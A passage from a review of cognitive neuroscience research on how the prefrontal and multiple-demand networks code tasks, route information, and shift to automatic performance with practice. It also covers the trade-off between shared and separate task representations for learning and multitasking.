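The researchers trained a decoder to tell red from green using prefrontal activity during C2. It also worked on activity during C1, even though the two tasks required different eye movements for the same colour. A decoder trained to identify eye movements during S1 also worked during C1. The colour signal came before the movement signal, and on individual trials its strength predicted the strength of the movement signal. During C1, the colour signal predicted movement only along the line that C1 used.

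These decoders pick out subspaces, sets of directions in the joint activity of many neurons. If each task had a completely separate code, a colour decoder trained on C2 would fail in C1. It would also fail if the population mixed colour and task at random, like the readout above, which was trained without squares. Tafazoli and colleagues found mixed selectivity in individual neurons, but the population as a whole represented colour in a form usable in both tasks.

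Because the monkeys were uncertain about the task, the team could see how the brain engages these parts. The team used prefrontal activity just before each picture appeared to estimate which task a monkey thought it was doing. After a switch to C1 from an earlier period of S1 (with C2 in between), this estimate gradually moved towards C1. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the shared colour decoder rose from 64% to 69%, and that of the shape decoder fell from 53% to 49%, no better than guessing. So when the task changed, the animals strengthened the relevant signal and weakened the irrelevant one, without needing a new code for colour. Roy's cells similarly weakened their signals for the scheme that did not apply.

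A difference between the tasks may explain why Tafazoli found a shared colour code and Roy found separate populations. C1 and C2 divide red from green in the same way, so they can share a colour code without interference. Roy's monkeys had to categorise one set of pictures using two conflicting boundaries.

The colour code carried over between tasks less well in the parietal cortex, the visual cortex and an area that helps control eye movements than in the prefrontal cortex. It did not carry over significantly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The code for eye movements carried over in every region recorded. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that a mix of regions that share codes and regions that share them less lets the brain reuse codes while protecting tasks from interference.

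The main limitation is that the experimenters designed these three tasks to have parts in common. Tasks as different as arithmetic and colour naming activate the same voxels in people, but this does not show that they share subspaces. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* reports only that overlapping voxels in frontal and parietal cortex encode different features of objects.

### Evidence for distinct classes of cell

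In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, fall into distinct groups. If any neuron could carry any mixture of variables, the cells would instead form a continuum. The team recorded from the neurons while rats made choices that depended on both an uncertain smell and the size of the reward. They then grouped the neurons by their responses, without first specifying what the groups should represent. Each group matched a single quantity in a simple model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that send their output to the striatum carried mainly one of these quantities, the overall value of the choice, which suggests that the groups reflected the neurons' wiring as well as the statistics of their responses.

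Other studies of frontal areas also report distinct groups of neurons. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) developed a test that compares two ways of grouping neurons, one of which ignores the task variables, and concluded that orbitofrontal neurons fall into classes. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* reports distinct populations for stimulus, choice and action in a part of the mouse frontal cortex that plans movements.

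A broader survey suggests that such classes are the exception. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 14,000 recorded units from 43 areas of the mouse cortex during a single decision task. Cells differed in an organized way from area to area. Within an area, clear classes were rare and mostly limited to the primary sensory areas, which receive input from the senses first. In almost every area, a linear readout could perform nearly all the classifications tested.

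These findings may conflict less than the debate implies. A region can contain recognisable groups of cells and still have enough variety within and between them for a high-dimensional code. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that, in monkeys comparing numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations. How selective a cell looks also depends on the task, because a cell that responds to only one of two variables may also respond to a third when experimenters add it.

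Some conclusions hold whether or not the analysis assigns each neuron a single variable. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that assumption and found that different layers of the mouse's orbitofrontal cortex carry different decision signals. They later dropped the assumption and reached the same view of the circuit.

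### Flexible codes and search

Flexible coding describes how a population of neurons represents information, and it is little evidence of what the brain does with that information. The readout *a* + *b* − 2*ab* solves a problem that no linear readout of the pure neurons can solve, but it does so in one step, without comparing alternatives and without an objective. A large enough population of mixed cells could support millions of classifications in the same way and still not meet the definition of an optimizer.

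Mixed selectivity doesn't require training. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a "reservoir", an artificial network whose random internal connections stay fixed during learning. About 99.9% of the network's 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity.

Tafazoli's results fit routing better than search. A signal for the current task determined which features the prefrontal cortex amplified and which movements they led to, as expected of a system that selects which information goes where. The monkeys had to discover the task by trial and error, but a running estimate that shifts towards C1 or S1 with each reward could produce the same gradual change without comparing possible plans.

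The orbitofrontal recordings come closer to the definition, since cells there represent the values of options and the circuit seems to compare them. But the experimenters supply the options, usually two at a time, and the region is not one of the multiple-demand network's core areas. In the lateral prefrontal experiments, the animals mostly applied a learned rule with one correct answer. They had little need to search, so the recordings were unlikely to reveal a search even if these cells can perform one. A better test would give the monkey several routes to a goal and look for activity, before it moves, that represents the routes it considers but does not take.

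## Decoding and connectivity studies of what the general system does

The multiple-demand network could help with a new problem in two ways. On the problem-solver account, the network itself works out the answer. In a matrix puzzle, it would find how the figures are related and derive the missing one, while other regions supplied the picture and moved the hand. On the routing account, the network selects the steps and binds their results, while other regions do the work that depends on content. In the same puzzle, it would pick two figures to compare, direct visual regions to the relevant detail, keep the result available and move on to the next comparison.

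Under both accounts, the network should be active during almost any hard task, and damage to it should reduce fluid intelligence. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to find out what information the network carries and how it affects the rest of the brain.

### Theories between the two accounts

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen's 2001 theory is close to the routing end. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex keeps the goal active and sends out biasing signals. In the Stroop task, these signals strengthen the pathway from ink colour to speech until it overrides the habit of reading the word. If the theory is right, the prefrontal cortex should carry the current rule, and disturbing the prefrontal cortex should weaken relevant information in other regions.

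Cole, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control*, extended this idea from overcoming habits to performing new tasks. They proposed that the frontoparietal network consists of flexible hubs, regions that quickly change which other parts of the brain they work with. If so, the network's connections should vary more from task to task than those of other networks. Tasks that share a rule should share part of their connection pattern, which would let a person do a new task by recombining familiar parts.

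Duncan's theory lies nearer the middle. *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (Duncan, 2010) describes intelligent behaviour as a mental program, in which a person assembles a series of sub-tasks to reach a goal. The network defines and controls the parts of the program, and reorganizes quickly when the person moves from one part to the next. In *The structure of cognition* (Duncan, 2013), each step is an attentional episode, and the network's core role is to assemble it. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* describes such an episode as a combination of inputs, computations and outputs, related to one another as the current goal requires.

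This involves more than routing as Miller and Cohen describe it, because a person facing a new problem has to decide what the sub-tasks are. Duncan compares mental programs to symbolic artificial intelligence, an older approach in which programs often reached a goal by breaking it into subgoals and searching for steps to achieve them. If the theory is right, a problem should become much easier when someone else divides it up.

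Other proposals are closer to the problem-solver account. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, argues that fluid reasoning may amount to representing the relations that matter for a task by binding each thing to its role. To represent that a triangle is above a circle, for example, the mind must bind the triangle to the upper position and the circle to the lower one. If so, dividing a problem should help less when each part still contains a hard-to-grasp relation. Some researchers go further and treat the prefrontal cortex as a learning algorithm that earlier learning has produced.

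### Decoding rules and relevant details

The decoding method that Haxby's team used for faces and objects can also show whether a region carries information about the rule a person is following. Cole and colleagues note that most attempts to decode task rules have been only modestly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

*Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* examined when the network carries each kind of information. People saw a stimulus in one of four positions, two on each side of the screen, and pressed one of four buttons. The colour of a central square indicated which of two rules linked positions to buttons. Each rule had two colours, so a decoder could not identify the rule just by identifying a colour.

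Functional MRI is too slow to follow events within a trial, so the researchers combined scans of 30 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from a separate group who had done the same task. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity hundreds of times a second but locates the activity poorly. For a given brain region, the researchers looked for moments when the conditions that looked alike in the MEG data also looked alike in that region's scans.

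Visual regions carried information about the side of the screen early on. Later, the multiple-demand network carried information about the rule and the finer distinction between two positions on the same side. The parts of the network around the insula and on the inner surface of the frontal lobe followed a different time course from its outer frontal and parietal parts. This is further evidence that the network divides into at least two parts, though the division differs from the one Du and colleagues found.

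The order of events fits a system that combines partly processed visual information with a rule. It fits a problem solver as well, which would need both the rule and the details and would receive them after the visual regions did. The problems were also not new to the participants, who had needed an average of almost nine blocks of training to learn the task.

The network is very selective in what information it encodes. In *Spatial and feature-selective attention interact to drive selective coding in frontoparietal cortex* (Dermody, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), 30 people viewed two spiky objects at once, one on each side of a cross. They kept their eyes on the cross, attended to one side and reported either the colour or the shape of the object there.

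Dermody and colleagues could decode the attended feature of the attended object from activity in the network, but not its other feature or anything about the other object. The network showed no sign that attending to an object strengthens all its features, as some theories of attention suggest, or that attending to colour strengthens colour everywhere, as others suggest.

They also describe an earlier MEG experiment with the same kind of display. Visual cortex at first carried information about both objects, while frontal cortex carried only the information the task required. Frontal patterns then helped predict a later, more selective pattern in visual cortex. This sequence would be expected if frontal cortex sent biasing signals to visual cortex, but a third region could also produce it by affecting frontal cortex first and visual cortex afterwards.

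### Connections that change with the task

To test the flexible-hub theory, Cole and colleagues needed many tasks that differed only in their rules. They made 64 by combining four logic rules, four sensory questions and four ways of responding. In one task, participants judged whether the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for two words. They pressed with the left index finger if it was, as for "grape" and "apple", and with the left middle finger if it wasn't, as for "leaf" and "candy".

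Fifteen people practised four of the tasks beforehand and first saw the other 60 in the scanner. They were over 90% accurate on both the practised and the new tasks. The researchers divided the brain into 264 regions belonging to ten networks, and estimated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together during each task. They corrected for the regions' average activity, so that two regions would not appear connected just because the task activated both.

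They then scored each connection by the standard deviation of its strength across the 64 tasks. A connection with a strength of 0.2 in half the tasks and 0.6 in the other half would score 0.2. A region's score was the average over its 263 connections.

The frontoparietal network had the highest score, 0.40, compared with an average of 0.36 for the whole brain. The difference was small but very consistent across people. The network's connections with all nine other networks varied, so a few unstable links do not explain the result. Several other control networks were also active during the tasks, but their connections changed less.

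The connections also carried information about the rules. A decoder trained on the new tasks identified the logic rule in the practised tasks 33% of the time, the sensory rule 32% and the response rule 40%, when guessing would give 25%. The sensory result was not statistically significant. The decoder identified all three rules together in 5% of cases, when guessing would give 1.6%. With four practised tasks in each of 15 people, that is apparently three cases out of 60, which is weak evidence on its own. More convincingly, tasks that shared more rules generally had more similar patterns of connections.

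These results fit well with the idea that the general system routes information, but activity in two regions can vary together because a third region affects both. A general system that solved problems itself would also need to exchange information with different regions as the task changed, so flexible connections don't show which region performs the computation.

Reusing parts can also cause tasks to interfere with each other. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, gives the example of a person who texts while talking and accidentally says a word they meant to type, because both tasks use the same store of words. A system with shared parts therefore needs some way to control which information gets through. In many models, a "gate" controls what enters working memory and when it can influence behaviour. Badre describes evidence that people carry over a way of operating this gate from one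 task to another, and that they are less efficient when it is wrong for the new task. This effect did not depend on changes in the stimuli or the rules, which suggests that learning how to direct information is partly separate from learning the content.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex during a scan

Stimulating one brain region can show whether it affects the information in another. In *Concurrent neuroimaging and neurostimulation reveals a causal role for dlPFC in coding*, Jackson, Feredoes and colleagues (2021) scanned 20 people while stimulating the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), part of the outer surface of the frontal lobe. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil against the head produces magnetic pulses that briefly disturb the tissue beneath.

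On each trial, people saw an object for a tenth of a second and reported either its colour (green or blue) or its form (angular or curved). Starting 75 milliseconds after the object appeared, they received three pulses that were either strong enough to disturb the tissue or too weak to have much effect. The table shows how accurately a decoder could identify the object's features from activity in other regions.

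| Region | Information decoded | Weak pulses | Strong pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the multiple-demand network | Relevant feature | 56.8% | 51.4% |
| Rest of the multiple-demand network | Irrelevant feature | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| Object-selective visual cortex | Colour | 57.9% | 48.1% |
| Object-selective visual cortex | Form | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| Colour-responsive visual cortex | Colour | 59.6% | 50.2% |
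| Colour-responsive visual cortex | Form | 51.9% | 50.9% |

Strong pulses reduced decoding of the relevant feature from the rest of the network to about chance, but did not detectably affect decoding of the irrelevant feature. The stimulated region therefore seems to strengthen relevant information. If it mainly suppressed distractions, disrupting it should have made the irrelevant feature easier to decode.

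The results in visual cortex fit the theory less well. Strong pulses weakened colour information there, which shows that the prefrontal cortex can affect specialized regions. But the loss was about the same whether or not colour was relevant, whereas a biasing signal should mainly support the information the task requires. The results of an earlier experiment by Feredoes and colleagues matched that prediction better. When people had to remember faces and ignore houses, stimulating the same part of the frontal lobe changed activity in the face area rather than the place area.

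The pulses in Jackson's study had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the lost information may not have been essential to the task, or other parts of the brain may have compensated for the loss. The team stimulated only one region, so disturbing another might have had the same effect. Even so, the study is the most direct evidence in people that part of the network influences what other regions represent, as the routing account requires.

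### Following new rules

People sometimes fail to follow a rule they can still recite. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, describe this as a limit on working memory for new rules. Unusually, the limit depends on how complex the instructions are as a whole rather than on how much a person has to do at any moment.

Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, looked for the same limit in the brain. Thirty-six people memorized either two or four new rules, each linking a geometric figure to a picture. One of the figures then appeared, followed by a stream of pictures at one per second, and people pressed a key whenever they saw the picture linked to that figure. Only one rule applied in each 29-second stretch, so the task at any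 moment was equally simple with two rules or four.

People with lower scores on a fluid intelligence test missed more targets when they had learned four rules, although everyone could recall all the rules before and after. Their multiple-demand network also responded more weakly to the important pictures, even when they answered correctly. Errors were rare overall, about 1% to 4%, so the differences in behaviour were small.

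The weaker response is surprising because researchers define the network by activity that rises with difficulty. But the extra difficulty here came from keeping the right rule in control while other rules competed with it, since the pictures needed the same simple decision in both conditions. Tschentscher and colleagues interpret the weak response as a failure to bring the relevant information to the foreground. This favours the routing account, because a person who can recognise a picture and press a key has no further problem to solve.

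### Matrix puzzles split into parts

Solving a new problem takes much more than following a known rule. *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the main difficulty in a reasoning puzzle is dividing it into parts. The study used four-cell matrix puzzles. The top row shows one figure changing into another, and the solver has to make the same changes to the lower left figure to produce the missing one.

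Each figure had three features attached to a small central shape. Suppose that along the top row a flag stays the same, a line turns on its side and a box turns black. The solver has to apply the same three rules to the figure below. Each rule is obvious on its own, but the solver first has to notice that the figure has three separate parts and compare them one at a time.

Ordinary matrix tests also require people to remember partial answers and combine them to choose between several options, often under time pressure. Duncan's team reduced these demands by asking people to draw the answer. Participants could work out one feature, draw it and forget it before starting on the next. In one experiment they had no time limit.

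The puzzles came in two layouts. The combined layout showed complete figures in a single matrix. The separated layout used one matrix for each feature, so the flag, the line and the box each appeared alone.

Adults with low fluid intelligence did badly on the combined puzzles, despite the lighter demands on memory and speed. With the separated layout, most of their errors disappeared, and they improved more than people with high fluid intelligence did. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017) reports that performance on the new test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a standard test of fluid intelligence.

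The gain suggests that low scorers can carry out each step but have trouble setting the steps up. Both layouts contain the same three changes and have the same answer, but the separated layout shows which details belong together and removes the others from view. If low scorers could not see that a line had turned on its side, could not draw, or had misunderstood the task, they should have failed with either layout. Forgetting partial answers is also unlikely to explain their failures, since those answers were already on the paper.

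Low scorers gained more than high scorers, but this is weaker evidence. People who already do well on the combined puzzles have little room to improve, so some difference was almost inevitable. The stronger evidence is that low scorers did well once somebody else had divided the puzzle.

O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10. The children drew 56% of the features correctly with the combined layout and 89% with the separated one. Their most common mistake was to draw the wrong one of two versions of a feature in the puzzle. On average, each child made this mistake on 7.8 of 30 features with the combined layout and 1.7 of 30 with the separated one.

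Low-scoring children, unlike low-scoring adults, gained no more than their peers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that most children of this age may divide problems about as poorly as low-scoring adults do.

Knowing the right strategy does not seem to be enough. Before the test, the experimenters led the children through examples one feature at a time. Children who did the separated puzzles first still did no better on the combined ones. They may have known to take the features in turn but failed to do it, like the people who could recite a rule but not follow it.

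Part of the gain may have other causes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two layouts may still differ in their demands on memory and speed. The separated layout is also less cluttered, which might help people who are easily distracted even if they know how to divide the puzzle. Ignoring clutter is arguably part of what Duncan means by attending to one part at a time, but it is a narrower ability than finding the parts.

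A larger limitation is that Duncan's team designed the puzzles to be trivial once divided into parts. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *a core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) concludes that standard tests of fluid intelligence measure the ability to organize a problem into easy parts. The correlation with the Culture Fair test supports this, but two tests can correlate even if they are hard for different reasons. Some puzzles have a single rule that is hard to find, such as keeping only the lines that appear in exactly one of two earlier figures. Dividing such a puzzle would not make it easier, and Chuderski's emphasis on grasping relations may better describe what makes it hard.

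The 2017 experiment tested behaviour, so it does not show which part of the brain does the dividing. The link to the multiple-demand network is indirect and depends mainly on the finding that people who lose more of the network tend to lose more fluid intelligence.

### How far the accounts can be told apart

The evidence favours routing when people already know the steps, and in most of these experiments the researchers had supplied them. Cole's participants read which three rules to combine, and Tschentscher's had memorized what each figure meant. These studies show how the brain carries out a plan, but they cannot show how it devises one.

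The experimenters also supplied the steps in the separated puzzles. To draw these puzzles, they had to work out which details formed a part and which the solver could ignore for the moment, which is a large part of solving the combined version. If the multiple-demand network works this out for a person who has no such help, then selecting the steps is not clearly a separate job from solving the problem. The network could be a router, with other regions comparing the shapes, and still make the decisions on which success depends.

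The results also don't show whether the general system makes those decisions by searching. Somebody might try several ways of grouping the details and keep the one that gives the most consistent rule, which would be a search guided by an objective. Or they might produce the same drawing by habitually comparing one detail across the row and then moving on to the next.

The accounts differ more clearly on problems that can't usefully be divided into steps. If the network only selects and binds steps, making a single step harder should mainly affect the region that carries it out, whereas if the network solves problems itself, it should also respond strongly. Hard visual judgements come close to this case, but results conflict on whether they activate the network, so the question remains open.

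## Practice studies and the shift from deliberate control to automatic performance

Someone learning to drive has to concentrate on the pedals, the mirrors and the road, but an experienced driver can hold a conversation while driving. Psychologists call the experienced driver's performance automatic, meaning that after long practice it needs little attention or deliberate control. Most imaging studies of the multiple-demand network test people soon after they have learned a task, so these studies may exaggerate how much everyday behaviour depends on the network.

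### Consistent and varied practice

In 1977 Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published two papers on what makes a task automatic. The second, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), reviews their earlier results and adds new experiments. On each trial, people memorized one to four characters, watched 20 displays of up to four characters flash past, and reported whether any of the memorized characters had appeared.

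With consistent mapping, a character that people searched for on one trial never appeared as a distractor on another. For example, they might always look for digits among consonants. With varied mapping, a letter such as K could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

Under varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember or inspect, as if they were comparing them one at a time. Under consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and people did better in the hardest condition than in the easiest one under varied mapping.

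However, people already know digits and letters as separate categories, which might have explained the advantage. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new people to look for nine consonants from one half of the alphabet among nine from the other half. Each display lasted 200 milliseconds. The participants detected just over half of the targets at first and about 90% after 1,500 trials. The experimenters then cut the display time to 120 milliseconds, and after 600 more trials people still detected about 82%. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well. The participants said they had rehearsed the target letters for roughly the first 600 trials and then gradually stopped.

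Next, the targets and distractors switched roles. Detection fell well below its level at the start of training, and people needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% again, compared with about 900 the first time. The old targets apparently kept drawing attention, which interfered even with deliberate search.

Repetition can make a task automatic only if the right responses stay the same. With consistent mapping, noticing a particular letter is always right, so every trial can strengthen the habit. When the mapping varies, a habit of noticing K helps on one trial and hurts on the next, so people have to keep consulting the current instructions however long they practise.

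### What changes in the brain

If deliberate performance depends on the multiple-demand network, activity there should fall with practice. Chein and Schneider (2005) pooled earlier imaging studies of practice and added a new experiment. They found that practice reduced activity in largely the same frontal and parietal areas across different kinds of task, and proposed that these areas form a domain-general control network for learning.

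The decline can begin within minutes. Yeon, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network*, scanned 45 people as they learned six new tasks. Each task had three versions, and people did two identical blocks of 30 trials for each version. A frontoparietal network was more active in the first block than in the second for all six tasks, and the difference was larger for versions that required more new learning. Fatigue or boredom alone would not easily explain why the difference varied with the amount of new learning. But the tasks were not very varied, because five of the six involved judging the tilt of a striped pattern.

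As activity in the network fell, the connections between its parts grew stronger, so the network was not simply becoming less involved in the task, at least at this early stage.

Bassett, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Learning-Induced Autonomy of Sensorimotor Systems*, followed 20 people as they practiced sequences of ten key presses for six weeks. They scanned each person's brain four times and divided it into 112 areas. For every two or three minutes of scanning, they sorted the areas into groups whose activity rose and fell together, then calculated how often each pair was in the same group.

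The movement areas stayed connected to one another throughout, as did the visual areas, but the two groups became less connected to each other. The strength of the connection between the groups had a correlation of −0.93 with the logarithm of the number of practice trials. This correlation is based on averages across participants, so it is weak evidence of how closely any one person followed the pattern. The change makes sense for this task because a beginner needs to see the cue for each key press, while a practised person needs only the first cue, which shows which sequence to perform.

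The remaining areas also worked together less as practice continued, and people with a greater decline tended to learn faster (correlation of 0.59). The connections that best predicted learning were mainly in the frontal lobe and the cingulate cortex. This fits the idea that practice reduces the need for deliberate control. But the "remaining areas" covered most of the brain, not just the multiple-demand network, and fast learners may have stopped using them because they had already mastered the sequences.

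Frontal and parietal activity doesn't always disappear with practice. *Sustained involvement of a frontal parietal network* (2005) reports a task in which activity persisted in one part of the right prefrontal cortex but declined in several premotor and parietal areas. A region in the left prefrontal cortex was active only when the task was new.

Cole's 64 rule combinations are the opposite of Shiffrin and Schneider's letter search, because people can perform them as soon as they have read the instructions. Yeon and colleagues note that studies of this kind generally find more frontal and parietal activity for new combinations than for practised ones. People can learn a new task from instructions in seconds, but performing it seems to rely more on the domain-general system than performing a well-practised task does.

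### Three explanations

A fall in frontoparietal activity with practice could mean that a specialized pathway has taken over the task. It could also mean that the same frontoparietal regions still do the task but more efficiently, or that people now remember the answer instead of working it out.

Gordon Logan proposed the memory explanation of automatic performance in 1988. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University summarize his theory. A person starts with an algorithm, a slow series of steps that is guaranteed to work, and stores a memory, or instance, each time they use it. When the same problem comes up again, the algorithm races against the stored memories, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

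If the fastest memory retrieval determines response time, adding memories should produce large gains at first and small ones later. Suppose that retrieval times are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m*. The fastest of *n* retrievals then takes *m*/*n* on average. Going from one memory to ten cuts the average retrieval time by 90%, but going from ten to twenty saves only another 5% of the original time.

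Logan's theory also predicts that automatic performance is specific to the practised items. Logan and Stuart Klapp tested this in 1991 with problems such as "A + 2 = C". Beginners count through the alphabet, so adding a larger number takes them longer. After practice, larger numbers hardly slowed people down on familiar problems, but did so again when they switched to new letters, because they had learned the answers rather than a faster way to count.

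The memory explanation is compatible with either of the others because it doesn't specify where the brain stores the memories. They could be in a specialized pathway or in the frontoparietal regions.

### Handover to a specialized region

The best evidence that a specialized pathway can take over comes from a 2026 study with much longer training, in which Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues had people sort blended pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories. Participants completed more than 30,000 trials over five to ten weeks, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026).

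Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* reports that researchers measured brain activity after about 6,000 trials and again after more than 30,000. At the first measurement, a visual area in the temporal lobe mostly passed information to the prefrontal cortex, which sorted it into categories. At the second, the visual area distinguished the categories itself, and category-related signals appeared in under 200 milliseconds. The visual area's connection with the prefrontal cortex had weakened, and its connection with areas that control movement had strengthened.

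People also became better at sorting cars while watching for coloured disks at the edge of the screen. The more the visual area had disconnected from the prefrontal cortex, the more they improved.

*Extensive training leads to temporal and spatial shifts of cortical activity* found a similar change using magnetic recordings. After people first learned a set of visual categories, their brain activity distinguished the categories starting at 275 milliseconds, with stronger activity in the prefrontal cortex. After more than 16,600 trials, it distinguished them starting at 113 milliseconds.

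These studies make it plausible that sorting visual categories relies less on the prefrontal cortex after practice, but the car study had only 11 participants, according to ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask*. Weaker connections and earlier signals also don't prove that the prefrontal cortex had become unnecessary. A more direct test would be to disrupt it with magnetic pulses after long practice and check whether people could still sort the cars.

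### Separation inside the general system

Kelly Garner and Paul Dux (2015) found a different change after less practice. In their experiment, people pressed a button with one hand to identify one of two shapes, and with the other hand to identify one of two sounds. They did the tasks sometimes separately and sometimes together. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* (Garner, Garrido and Dux, 2020) gives the full design. Of 100 people, half practised these tasks and half practised a visual search, for 3,024 trials over three sessions. Everyone had a brain scan before and after the practice.

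After practice, a decoder could tell the two tasks apart more accurately from activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, and in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. If a specialized pathway had taken over, the frontoparietal regions should have carried less information about the tasks. People whose brain activity separated the tasks more also improved more at doing them together. The University of Queensland (2015) reports that the separation appeared only in the group that had practised the two tasks, so it was not a general effect of practice or of a second scan.

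Garner and colleagues infer that practice may reduce competition within the frontoparietal system rather than shift processing to other regions. In a later analysis of the same data, they linked the improvement with practice to changes in communication between the putamen and a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. They acknowledge that a region missing from their model could have produced the apparent link.

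The 2015 result supports the efficiency explanation for this pair of tasks, but not necessarily for automatic performance in general. The participants did about a tenth as many trials as the people who sorted cars, and Cox's team treated even 6,000 trials as initial learning, so a handover might come later. The tasks also differed in what a visual area could usefully learn. The cars were hard to tell apart, while the two shapes were easy to distinguish and people mainly had to remember which button went with each shape. Continuing the shape and sound tasks to 30,000 trials would help show whether the amount of practice or the kind of task explains the different results.

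Task representations can also separate outside the general system. *Multitasking practice eliminates modality-based interference by separating task representations* studied 54 people who practised combinations of senses and responses. Their improvement on awkward combinations was linked to better separation in the auditory cortex. The researchers did not find the relevant differences in frontoparietal regions.

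### The trade-off between learning quickly and doing two things at once

In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen attribute the brain's limits on multitasking to representations that several tasks share. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), sharing is still worthwhile because a network that uses the same representation for related tasks can learn them faster and generalize better.

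A small network with two inputs and two outputs shows the problem. The inputs are the colour of printed letters and the word they spell, each of which can be red or green. The outputs are a spoken answer and a key press. The network must be able to use either output to respond to either input, which makes four tasks: name the colour, read the word aloud, press a key for the colour, and press a key for the word.

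Let *c* be 1 if the print is red and −1 if it is green, and let *w* be 1 if the word is RED and −1 if it is GREEN. Each output is "red" if its total input is positive and "green" if it is negative.

In a network with shared representations, one unit represents the colour and another represents the word, and each connects to both outputs, the voice and the key. A control signal turns on the unit required for the current task. For colour naming, it turns on only the colour unit, so the voice receives *c* and gives the right answer. The key also receives *c*, but its response does not matter during this task.

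If the network has to name the colour and press a key for the word at the same time, it must turn on both units, so each output receives *c* + *w*. A network with a separate unit for each of the four tasks can instead send *c* only to the voice and *w* only to the key.

| Print | Word | Correct answers (voice, key) | Shared units: total at each output | Separate units: voice, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
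| Red | RED | Red, red | 2 | 1, 1 |
| Red | GREEN | Red, green | 0 | 1, −1 |
| Green | RED | Green, red | 0 | −1, 1 |
| Green | GREEN | Green, green | −2 | −1, −1 |

The shared network can't produce an answer when the colour and the word don't match. It has to do the two tasks one after the other, even though they use different inputs and outputs.

Separate units take longer to learn. Suppose that learning each representation takes 100 trials of three seconds, ignoring the time needed to connect it to a response. The shared network then needs 200 trials to learn its two representations, and the separate network needs 400 to learn its four, which is ten more minutes of training. If doing the two tasks in turn adds half a second each time, the separate network makes up for the extra training after 1,200 occasions, so sharing is better for someone who will do the pair of tasks only a few times.

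*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* uses an ideal learner to work out when separate task representations are worth the delay in learning. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep networks that learn more complex tasks. Training the networks on one task at a time or on several at once controlled whether the tasks shared representations. The researchers also built an algorithm that adjusts the choice between these training methods when the penalty for doing tasks in turn is unknown.

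In simulations, Samuel Feng and colleagues (2014) found that even modest overlap between pathways severely limits how many tasks a network can do at once, almost regardless of the network's size, so even a large brain could face this limit.

Human evidence fits parts of this account. According to *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation*, Schumacher and colleagues found that with enough training, people could do two tasks together as efficiently as separately. In one task they responded to pictures by pressing keys, and in the other they responded to sounds by speaking.

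In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) trained 178 people, most of them on doing two tasks at once, and passed a weak electric current through the scalp of some participants during training. Among those who received the current over the left prefrontal cortex, people whose brain patterns for the trained tasks became harder to tell apart in certain regions improved more on a visual search task they had not practised. This is consistent with the idea that overlap between these patterns helps people transfer what they learn, but it is a correlation within part of the sample.

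However, a shared rule does not always speed learning. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to predict whether imaginary seeds would grow. The answer depended on sun and water for one kind of seed, and on the seed's position on a map for the other. The two tasks had the same underlying rule for half the participants and different rules for the rest. Participants with the shared rule averaged 60% correct during training, compared with 67% for the others, although the researchers had expected the shared rule to help.

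The screen always showed both kinds of information, and people had to ignore one. The irrelevant information might therefore have affected their answers through a shared representation, much as the word interferes with the colour in the small network. With practice, the brain patterns for the two similar tasks moved apart, and the difference in accuracy shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. An artificial network also needed more training to separate tasks with similar rules. Shared structure can therefore slow learning even without multitasking.

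### Practice in brains and training in artificial networks

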